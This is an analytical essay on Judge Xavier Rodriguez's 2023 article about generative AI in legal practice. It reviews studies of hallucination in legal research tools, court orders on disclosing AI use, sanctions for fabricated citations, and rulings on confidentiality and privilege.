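# Judge Xavier Rodriguez's "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Practice of Law" (2023)

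## The article, its author and its account of the technology

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Practice of Law* (2023) is a survey article by Xavier Rodriguez, a United States district judge in San Antonio, Texas. Rodriguez explains generative AI to lawyers, applies their existing professional duties to it, and lists questions that courts, rule makers and ethics committees would have to settle. Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce new text, images, audio or video on request. The best-known example in 2023 was ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had released in November 2022. Lawyers quickly began using it, some with bad results. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT.

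Rodriguez has been a federal judge since 2003 and earlier sat on the Texas Supreme Court. He edited a handbook on electronic discovery, the exchange of emails and other digital records between the sides in a lawsuit, and teaches the subject at St. Mary's University School of Law. In Smith's interview *Responsibly Diving into Generative AI with Judge Xavier Rodriguez*, for the discovery-software company Everlaw, he traced his interest in technology partly to a case from around 2001, when he was still a practicing lawyer. His client said an email proved the other side had agreed to a contract worth several million dollars, but nobody could find the email. The article grew out of research notes for an AI task force of the State Bar of Texas. Rodriguez became frustrated with the task force's pace and turned the notes into his own paper.

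His publisher, the Sedona Conference, is a nonprofit institute in which judges, practising lawyers and academics write guidance on complex litigation, and it is best known for its principles on electronic documents. The Sedona Conference (2023) announced the article on September 26, before publishing it in volume 24 of its journal, where it has 44 pages and 121 footnotes. Rodriguez wrote for attorneys who needed a basic understanding of the technology, and for the state bars, courts and rules committees that might have to make changes because of it.

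Rodriguez excludes the larger policy debate over AI at the outset and assumes that legislators and regulators will act on it. He also leaves several legal questions for others, including who owns a patent on a device that AI designed, who pays when an AI system injures someone, and whether collecting training data from the internet infringes copyright. The article is still very broad. The trade blog eDiscovery Today listed 24 headings, which run from client confidentiality, court filings and evidence through employment, immigration and health care law to billing, legal education and the judiciary. Some topics get only a paragraph, and the one on billing consists mostly of questions.

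Much of the article rests on the Model Rules, the American Bar Association's (ABA's) model code of lawyers' professional duties. Each state adopts its own version of the rules, and lawyers must follow that version rather than the ABA's. Rodriguez opens with a comment to the rule on competence, which says lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". He numbers the rule 1.01, as Texas does, but the ABA numbers it 1.1.

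### Why language models make things up

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, the kind of generative AI that writes text by predicting the next word or word fragment. During training, the software processes an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit that text well. When someone types a request, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one of the likelier ones to the text and repeats the process. Rodriguez's one-sentence description of this step comes from the *Guardian* columnist John Naughton.

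He then uses it to explain hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. He writes that the causes are "not fully understood" but offers two. When a model compresses the language of its training data, it merges concepts that should stay separate. It is also a probabilistic system, which produces text without sorting statements into true and false.

A case citation, for example, has a rigid form: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model that has processed many thousands of citations can fill in each part plausibly without having a record of any particular case, and the prediction step does not check whether the case exists.

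This account has held up well for one written in the summer of 2023. A third element, the computing rule of "garbage in, garbage out", fits less well. The rule explains why a model trained on prejudiced decisions might reproduce the prejudice, which was Rodriguez's main concern in that passage, but not why a model invents cases. A model trained only on accurate court opinions could still join the parties of one case to the page number of another.

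The article also does not discuss the tone of a model's output, which matters to a lawyer reading it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review in an online journal for legal researchers, describes a 2024 study that found no correlation between how confident a model sounded and how often it was right. Later stages of training may make this problem worse, because they reward definite answers over admissions of doubt.

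### Did accuracy "greatly improve"?

Rodriguez predicted that as the tools matured "their accuracy will likely greatly improve". As evidence, he cited their growth in size, from 117 million internal parameters in OpenAI's first model of 2018 to a reported trillion or more in GPT-4, the company's leading model in 2023. A larger model is not necessarily more accurate, so this was weak support, but the prediction turned out to be fairly good. He also suggested, more specifically, that new products built on archives of legal documents "may" give better answers.

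Accuracy on legal questions was low at first. The same 2024 study, *Large Legal Fictions* by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, tested the general-purpose models of 2023 on more than 800,000 checkable questions about court cases. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them, its predecessor GPT-3.5 on 69%, and Meta's Llama 2 on 88%.

Legal publishers released their products within months of the article. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, and Thomson Reuters launched Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in November and Ask Practical Law AI in January 2024. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a chosen set of documents and the model answers from the results. If a lawyer asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system finds the case in a legal database and gives the model the record along with the question, so the model can take the year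 from the record. Without retrieval, the model would have to rely on what it retained about the case from training. Rodriguez told Smith that he expected such tools to be "a big help". A Thomson Reuters executive went further, claiming in February 2024 that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues published the first systematic test of that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions afterwards to suit a result. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to the three products, and to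 GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the first graders on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

Their definition of hallucination is broader than the popular one. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source for a claim the source does not support. Refusals and answers without citations count as incomplete.

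| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so retrieval helped, but how much it helped depends on whether one counts the incomplete answers. Without them, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its remaining answers and Westlaw's product in 44%. Magesh and colleagues concluded that when Westlaw's product and Ask Practical Law AI did give answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's longer answers may explain part of its result. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for at least one mistake.

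The errors were often subtle. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's product attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of its holding in *Robers v. United States*. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. A lawyer who checks only that a case exists will miss such errors. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had the same problem with the Westlaw and Lexis tools on a question about temporary insanity in Missouri. The answer sounded reasonable, but the cited case did not contain what the tool attributed to it.

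Retrieval is difficult in law. Search software typically picks documents whose wording resembles the question, but a closely matching passage can come from the wrong state or from a decision that has since been overruled. Lexis+ AI, for example, gave the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law two years after the Supreme Court had overturned it. Many legal questions also can't be answered from a single document. Even when the software retrieves the right opinion, the model has to distinguish what the court decided from what one of the parties argued.

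The breakdown suggests that trick questions did not inflate the error rates, since accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions and lower on those closest to a lawyer's ordinary work. The age of the test is a better objection. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to concern older versions of the products. That is fair, although researchers still rely on the study. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) cites its rate of one wrong answer in six as evidence that the problem persists.

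Newer measurements are more favourable, though not in every respect. In a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students completed legal tasks. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced false material.

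For its *VLAIR* report of October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI gave 200 American legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. According to LLRX, the legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers about 70%. The results do not include Westlaw or Lexis. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. The test therefore cannot show how much the products that Magesh and colleagues examined have improved.

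It does bear on the question of whether an AI system's makers designed it for lawyers, which Rodriguez marked as the most important one for lawyers to ask. ChatGPT, a general product, matched the specialised ones on accuracy and beat their average on five types of question. It had web search switched on, which is a form of retrieval. Access to sources seems to have mattered more than design for the profession, at least for getting the answer right. LLRX still rates the legal products higher for reliable citations.

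Both kinds of product did worse on harder work. Accuracy fell by 14 points when the question called for a survey of the law in all 50 states. This weakness matters because Westlaw and Lexis both sell AI surveys of this kind. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that LexisNexis promises to do in minutes what used to take weeks.

Rodriguez's general prediction was right. GPT-4 in 2023 gave false answers to more than half of the questions in the Dahl study, and by July 2025 ChatGPT with web search was answering four in five research questions correctly and outscoring lawyers. The two tests are too different to show how much the models improved, but they clearly did improve, and they have advanced further since. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes the improvement since 2024 as "leaps and bounds", but notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April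 2026.

Rodriguez did not foresee that legal research tools would come to err typically by citing a real case for the wrong proposition. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing for this error by asking whether the cited authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. Invented cases still occur, but they come largely from consumer chatbots. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the worldwide count of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material at more than 2,000.

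### The price of reading a case file

Rodriguez thought that cost might limit lawyers' use of the technology for a while. In August 2023 the largest GPT-4 model cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.12 per 1,000 tokens of output. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 words. He warned that the cost of processing entire case files "could be significant" but did not estimate it.

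A 5,000-page record with 250 words to the page has 1.25 million words, or about 1.67 million tokens, so a single reading cost $100. A ten-page summary would have added 40 cents. This is a small expense for a large lawsuit, though a lawyer who asked ten separate questions about the whole record would have paid for ten readings.

The size of the record was a more serious obstacle. That version of GPT-4 could take in about 32,000 tokens at once, or just under 100 pages. A lawyer would have had to split the record into more than fifty pieces, and could not have used a single request to compare testimony near the beginning with an exhibit near the end.

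Rodriguez expected prices to fall as competition grew. In November 2023 OpenAI offered a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, at $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens, which lowered the price of the same reading to about $17. The new model could also take in four times as much text.

### Details that aged

Rodriguez wrongly called the free version of ChatGPT "open source". Anyone may inspect, copy and run the code of open-source software, but ChatGPT was a closed commercial service. He evidently meant that it was open to the public and that its operator might keep what users typed. The distinction matters for confidentiality because a firm can run an open-source model on its own computers and send nothing to an outside company.

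In a footnote on the speed of progress, Rodriguez repeated the widely reported claim that GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez re-examined that figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). It came from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed once. Martínez estimated that, among people taking the exam for the first time, GPT-4 stood at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. GPT-4 had still plainly passed, but its weaker result was on the essays, the part of the exam that most resembles legal work.

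Rodriguez expected the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act to take effect by the end of 2023. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and he corrected the date in a later version of the article.

### Versions and reception

That later version is *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law in Texas* (2023), which Rodriguez published in the *South Texas Law Review* (volume 63, page 1). *San Antonio Lawyer*, a local bar magazine, reprinted it in three parts in 2024. Most of the text is the same. Rodriguez substituted Texas's rules for the ABA's, added President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and mentioned guidance that other state bars had issued in the meantime. He also sharpened his judgment of the state of the technology, from "a work in progress" in the Sedona version to "has not been tested adequately" in the Texas reprint, which was reasonable before Magesh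 and colleagues released their results. He did not change the forecast about accuracy or the August 2023 prices, which were well out of date by the time the magazine printed them.

The first responses came from Rodriguez's own field. The day after the announcement, Michael Berman, a Baltimore litigator who also teaches electronic discovery, published a long and warm notice, *A Review of Sedona's "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Practice of Law"* (Berman, 2023). He judged the article "excellent, readable, and comprehensive" and thought its most interesting part might be the section on training, where Rodriguez compares writing a good prompt to constructing a good database search. The review is mainly summary and quotation. Berman did not test the technical claims, and he quoted the sentence about "open source" ChatGPT twice without comment. He did add that orders requiring lawyers to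 disclose their use of AI had always bothered him, and that he was glad to find a federal judge who objected to them too.

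## False citations and orders to disclose AI use

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an ordinary injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers opposed a motion to dismiss by citing at least six nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, notes that Castel punished them for "doubling down" as well as for the original mistake.

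In note 47, a footnote about checking citations, Rodriguez cites the case for the fact that the lawyers were sanctioned. The order he cites cannot support this, because it is dated May 26, 2023, almost four weeks before Castel imposed any sanction. The sanctions opinion is a separate document, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes refreshing Westlaw and Lexis for it on the night of June 22. The slip does not affect Rodriguez's argument, and his note 24 correctly relies on a Reuters report of the June decision.

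### Why Rodriguez opposed disclosure orders

After *Mata*, some judges ordered filers to disclose whether they had used AI, and sometimes to certify that they had checked its output. Rodriguez thought these orders "likely unnecessary" because lawyers already had to check what they filed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have a basis in evidence. Model Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of fact or law to a court. Whatever software produced an invented case, a lawyer who files it without looking it up has not made a reasonable inquiry.

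Rodriguez also objects to the wording of the orders. AI is now part of so many products that a lawyer who must disclose any use of it might have to report using Westlaw, Lexis, the editing program Grammarly or a translation tool. He supposes that the judges meant generative AI. If a court issues any order, he writes, it should "merely state that attorneys are responsible for the accuracy of their filings".

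This argument depends mostly on Rule 11, because Model Rule 3.3 applies only to what a lawyer does knowingly, and a lawyer who trusts an invented citation does not know it is false. Rodriguez was unsure whether careless reliance on AI would break the professional rules, and he suggested that rules committees might clarify them. That is slightly at odds with his view that the existing rules are enough. Rule 11 also covers only civil cases in trial courts, so criminal cases and appeals depend on other rules.

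Rodriguez cites a then-forthcoming article in *Judicature*, a journal for judges, in which Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown made a similar argument. They wrote that Rule 11 and Rule 26(g), its counterpart for discovery papers, were sufficient, and that individual judges' orders deterred legitimate uses of AI. The two articles were not entirely independent, since Rodriguez thanks Grossman, among others, for help with his.

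### The case for disclosure

The reminder Rodriguez prefers also repeats Rule 11, which weakens the objection that an order repeats an existing duty. A reminder is worth issuing only if some filers do not know the rule or do not think of it in time. A certificate arguably helps those filers more, because they have to sign it at the moment when checking matters. A judge can also use it to identify filings that need a closer look.

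Disclosure rules also make enforcement simpler. A judge who applies Rule 11 may have to decide how much checking was reasonable, but a missing disclosure is easy to prove once the lawyer admits using AI. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) describes such a case. Javier Perez, who represented a plaintiff suing the charter school network KIPP Texas, used ChatGPT to prepare parts of the client's sworn declaration and did not disclose it. Under a local rule of the Northern District of Texas, his silence counted as certifying that he had not used generative AI. In October 2025, Judge Ed Kinkeade ordered him to pay the costs of KIPP's reply and take two hours of classes on AI.

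Kinkeade also found a violation of Rule 11, because the declaration contained invented quotations and unsupported factual claims. He could therefore have sanctioned Perez without the disclosure rule. The rule gave him an additional, simpler ground for sanctions, but it had not prompted Perez to disclose the AI use in time.

Rodriguez objected in 2023 that disclosure orders were too broad. Later orders usually specify generative AI, as he thought they should, but Westlaw and Lexis now include generative AI themselves. Requiring lawyers to disclose their use of those tools is less absurd than it seemed to him, because the tools make mistakes too. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, cites an April 2026 decision in which a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of mistakes remains with tools from trusted providers.

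The more serious problem is that disclosure becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If nearly every brief comes with a certificate, the certificates will not help a judge choose which briefs to check.

### What the courts decided

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers and people representing themselves certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the generated text for accuracy. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reported that a Texas federal judge was among the opponents. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation" (side disputes about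 the certificate itself).

The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in June 2024. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* instead reminded lawyers to check their filings and said that "I used AI" would not excuse an offense. Grimm called this a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, and he and Grossman hoped other courts would follow.

In Texas, they mostly did not. All four federal districts now have some rule or order on AI, and in three of them at least one judge's court requires disclosure of AI use.

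| Court | Date | Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, proposed rule | November 2023, dropped June 2024 | Disclosure duty | Certify no generative AI, or human review |
| Fifth Circuit, notice | June 2024 | Reminder | Check filings for truth and accuracy |
| Southern District of Texas, general order | May 2025 | Reminder | Whoever signs is responsible for the contents |
| Northern District of Texas, Local Rule 7.2 | In force by 2025 | Disclosure duty | Disclose generative AI; silence certifies that there was none |
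| Eastern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Bill Davis | April 2026 | Disclosure duty | Name each tool, explain its use, certify accuracy |
| Western District of Texas, Judge Ernest Gonzalez | June 2026 | Reminder and disclosure duty | Name the tool, certify accuracy and confidentiality |

The Eastern District order came out of a hearing in *Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), in which a self-represented plaintiff admitted that errors in his part of a joint report came from generative AI. Davis admonished him and, the same day, required a certificate from everyone who files in his court. The district's local rules already contained warnings about AI, but Davis evidently did not think they were enough.

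Gonzalez sits in the Del Rio division of Rodriguez's district. His *Standing Order Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is final. He signed it on June 25, and the clerk filed it that day. It opens with the kind of Rule 11 reminder that Rodriguez favored, then extends a certificate that Gonzalez already required in criminal cases to civil ones. Filers must also certify that their use of AI did not expose confidential information, a matter Rule 11 does not cover. The order applies only to Gonzalez's cases.

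Judges' responses also vary nationally, and there seems to be no exact count of their AI orders. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (Martinson, 2025) refers to "dozens of federal judges" with AI orders or rules. In 2025, judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania added certification requirements, while Randy Crane, chief judge of the Southern District of Texas, issued only a reminder. A few earlier orders had banned any use of AI to draft court papers.

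Florida instead changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library reports. Such a rule warns filers without requiring them to say which software produced the text, so it avoids Rodriguez's objection about Westlaw and Grammarly. Verification would also catch citation errors made by people.

### *Fletcher v. Experian*

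The Fifth Circuit returned to the subject in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (February 2026). Robert Fletcher had sued a lender and a credit reporting agency, saying that someone had opened a car finance account in his name. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer had not done even a minimal investigation and ordered the lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the other side's legal fees. Heather Hersh, of the same firm, filed the reply brief on appeal. The Fifth Circuit vacated the award in January 2026, but by then the judges had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in Hersh's brief. The brief attributed most of the quotations to real decisions, and it said that one decision had reversed a sanction when it had affirmed it.

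Hersh first answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the judges asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges searched the public summaries of the cited cases and found none of the false quotations. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that Hersh had taken no steps to verify it. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been more forthcoming.

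Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod, who wrote the opinion, relied on a federal appellate rule against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and on the court's inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. "The rules we have are well equipped to handle these types of cases," she wrote. Her court, which hears appeals from Rodriguez's decisions, took essentially the same position as he does.

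The facts also partly support the other side. The judges needed two rounds of questions to establish that Hersh had used AI. The certificate their court had rejected would have required her to address the point when she filed. An earlier sanction had not deterred her either. In June 2025 a magistrate judge had found that she acted recklessly in another case and warned that similar conduct would likely bring a monetary penalty. But a lawyer willing to mislead a court of appeals might also have signed a false certificate.

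### Does the growth in false citations count against Rodriguez?

Elrod described false citations as a problem "getting worse—not better" and cited 239 American cases involving lawyers from Charlotin's database. By October 2026, Vaquill AI had counted 587 in the same database, although the two counts may use slightly different definitions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the worldwide total, for lawyers and everyone else, had reached 2,334 in November.

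These are court decisions, and not all of them punished anyone. They include warnings as well as fines. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he calls a judgment call. Vaquill AI found that 116 of the 587 lawyer entries had a professional sanction and 158 had a monetary amount, with a median of $3,000.

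Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland bar, gives American totals from the database as 11 for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for about the first seven months of 2026. Some of this steep increase may reflect better record-keeping, since Charlotin only started the database in April 2025.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives worldwide counts of 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. But decisions seem to reach the database late. The four quarterly counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If later additions account for the difference, the counts for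 the most recent quarters will also grow. Errors have also become harder to spot, since many are now false quotations from real cases, as in *Fletcher*.

When the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt its proposed certificate, it concluded that existing rules were sufficient to deter misconduct with AI. The growth in false citations through early 2026 counts against that conclusion, because the rules plainly did not deter enough misconduct. Rodriguez had made the narrower argument that a separate order adds little to a duty lawyers already have. Testing that argument would require finding out whether courts with disclosure orders get fewer false citations than courts that issue only reminders or nothing.

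There does not appear to be a good comparison of this kind. False citations have continued under both approaches, and Elrod's examples of lawyers' cases come from all four Texas districts. A simple comparison of courts would also mislead, because judges often issue disclosure orders after they have seen false citations, as Davis and Gonzalez did. The number of filings prepared with AI has also risen, and nobody knows how many contain undetected errors. On this evidence, disclosure orders have not solved the problem, but it isn't clear that they are useless. If Charlotin is right about the recent decline, better software has done more than either kind of order.

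### People without lawyers

Rodriguez also worried about self-represented litigants. He predicted that ChatGPT might give them "unmerited confidence" in their cases, burden the courts with nonexistent citations and lead to more filings than courts were ready for. In 2023 he had only one example, a prisoner in Oregon who said that ChatGPT had helped him find new arguments for a late petition. The court still rejected the petition as too late.

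He was right about the volume. Self-represented litigants filed about 23,000 new federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) studied records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The self-represented share had long averaged 11% and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase occurred in types of case that depend on formulaic documents, but not in more complex ones. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, though it does not prove that AI was.

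*The New Pro Se* (2026) provides more direct evidence by using writing style to identify complaints that AI probably helped to draft, with a threshold set against complaints from before generative AI. In civil rights and certain other statutory cases, the method flagged a net 13.9% of recent complaints that did not use a standard form. The flagged complaints contained more citations. They also came disproportionately from people with no earlier federal case on record, which suggests that AI is bringing in new litigants and not only helping habitual ones file more.

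It is harder to say whether their confidence is "unmerited" because neither study measured confidence, but the outcomes are consistent with that description. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and *The New Pro Se* reports no advantage in win rates. AI may have made the complaints worse, or it may have led people to bring weak claims they would otherwise have dropped. Levy told MLex that it remains "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win.

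Rodriguez's passage on litigants without lawyers leaves out the possible benefits of AI for them. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge in Brooklyn's federal court, said she had seen better pleadings and more informed responses from them. She had also read a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that its cases did not exist. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is more hopeful about Shah and Levy's data than they are, and treats it as a hint that AI might be helping people get to court.

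The prediction about false authorities has proved the most accurate. In Vaquill AI's October 2026 count, self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, or 59%. Pfefferkorn had already found, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, that they made up the majority in 2025.

This weakens Rodriguez's case against disclosure orders more than the overall growth does. Rule 11 binds people without lawyers, but the Model Rules do not, and many of these litigants have probably never heard of either. The order he recommended would tell "attorneys" that they are responsible for accuracy, so it would not address the group that files most of the known false citations. Davis's certificate does address them, but it may also discourage some of them. Martinson notes that legal scholars have criticized AI orders for creating more barriers for people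 without lawyers. A plain instruction to look up every case before filing, with links to free databases of court opinions, would give them the same warning with less risk of discouraging them.

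## Confidentiality, supervision, bias and evidence

Rodriguez thought existing rules already covered false citations. He was less certain about most other questions and left many of them to ethics committees, rule makers and later cases. Two ethics committees and several trial judges have since answered some of those questions.

### Confidentiality

Model Rule 1.6 generally forbids lawyers to reveal confidential information about a client. A lawyer who pastes a client's documents into a chatbot sends them to the company that runs it. Rodriguez warned that some companies train their models on what users type and that company employees might see it, and he singled out the free version of ChatGPT. He thought the terms of service for paid versions arguably reduced the risk. But hackers could break into any outside provider, so lawyers still had to check its security.

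Whether a service is free or paid is a useful rule of thumb, but the contract matters more, because a company can charge for a subscription and still reserve the right to keep or reuse what its customers type. The ABA's ethics committee addressed this risk in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), mainly for "self-learning" tools, which store what users enter and draw on it for later answers, possibly to other people. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

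Texas is somewhat less strict. In *Opinion 705* (2025), the state's Committee on Professional Ethics wrote that lawyers should be "reasonably satisfied" that a tool will not reveal confidential information or let others use it against the client. If they are not, they must at least consult the client and get consent before using it. Even with a secure tool, they should consider telling clients about the risks and "may need" consent. The committee suggests reading the terms of service and perhaps renegotiating them, which a large firm can do more easily than a lawyer working alone. It wrote the opinion at the request of the state bar's AI task force, apparently the one whose pace had frustrated Rodriguez.

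Rodriguez's most specific warning concerned protective orders, which limit what each side in a lawsuit may do with the other's confidential documents. Many require the lawyers to destroy the documents when the case ends. He pointed out that a lawyer who had uploaded them to an AI tool might be unable to certify that they had been destroyed.

Federal courts now issue orders on this problem. The law firm Fredrikson describes a July 2025 order in Minnesota, in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, that banned putting confidential material into any generative AI platform, however secure. In Colorado, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell issued a narrower order in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). The parties may use AI on confidential material only if the contract bars the provider from storing the material, training on it or disclosing it to others, and lets the user delete everything on demand.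 The standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not meet these conditions.

A Kansas court went further in one respect. Its order in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, according to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery*, prohibits using publicly accessible AI tools on any material exchanged in discovery, including documents that are not confidential. The court reasoned that nobody can practically retrieve data once it has become part of a model. A provider can delete a stored file, but training on that file has already changed the model's internal numbers, and there is no simple way to undo the change. Rodriguez asked only whether the terms of service covered deletion. If a model trains on uploads, the provider may be unable to remove their effect on the model, even if its terms promise deletion.

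### *Heppner* and *Warner*

Rodriguez was concerned with what lawyers type into AI systems. Two rulings in February 2026 dealt with people who had used chatbots on their own, and both depended on the difference between attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness. Sharing a privileged communication with almost any outsider ends the privilege, but work product usually loses its protection only if it goes to the opponent or is likely to reach them.

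In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a corporate executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, though he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents that recorded the exchanges. Heppner claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine protected them.

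Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, rejected both claims. Claude is not a lawyer, which alone defeated the privilege claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, but he noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time. He added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an outside expert who helps a lawyer understand a client's accounts.

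Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy is his least convincing. Email and cloud storage companies also reserve the right to disclose data in some circumstances, and clients routinely use both to communicate with lawyers. Rakoff answered that using such software does not make anything privileged. That is true, but it does not explain why a provider's policy should destroy a privilege that otherwise exists.

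In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), a civil case in Michigan, the defendants demanded all documents about Sohyon Warner's use of AI tools in the lawsuit, including ChatGPT. Warner was representing herself. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand on February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court. Patti's first reason was that the defendants had filed their motion 18 days after the discovery deadline. He also held, in the alternative, that the material was protected as work product, a protection that people without lawyers may claim. He reasoned that Warner had not waived it by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and she had not given anything to her opponent.

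Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) treats them as conflicting, while Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* finds the same established principles applied to different facts. The results are fairly easy to reconcile. Patti did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied. Rakoff found that Heppner had no work-product protection to waive, so he did not hold that using AI waives it. Warner also represented herself, while Heppner had lawyers but worked without them.

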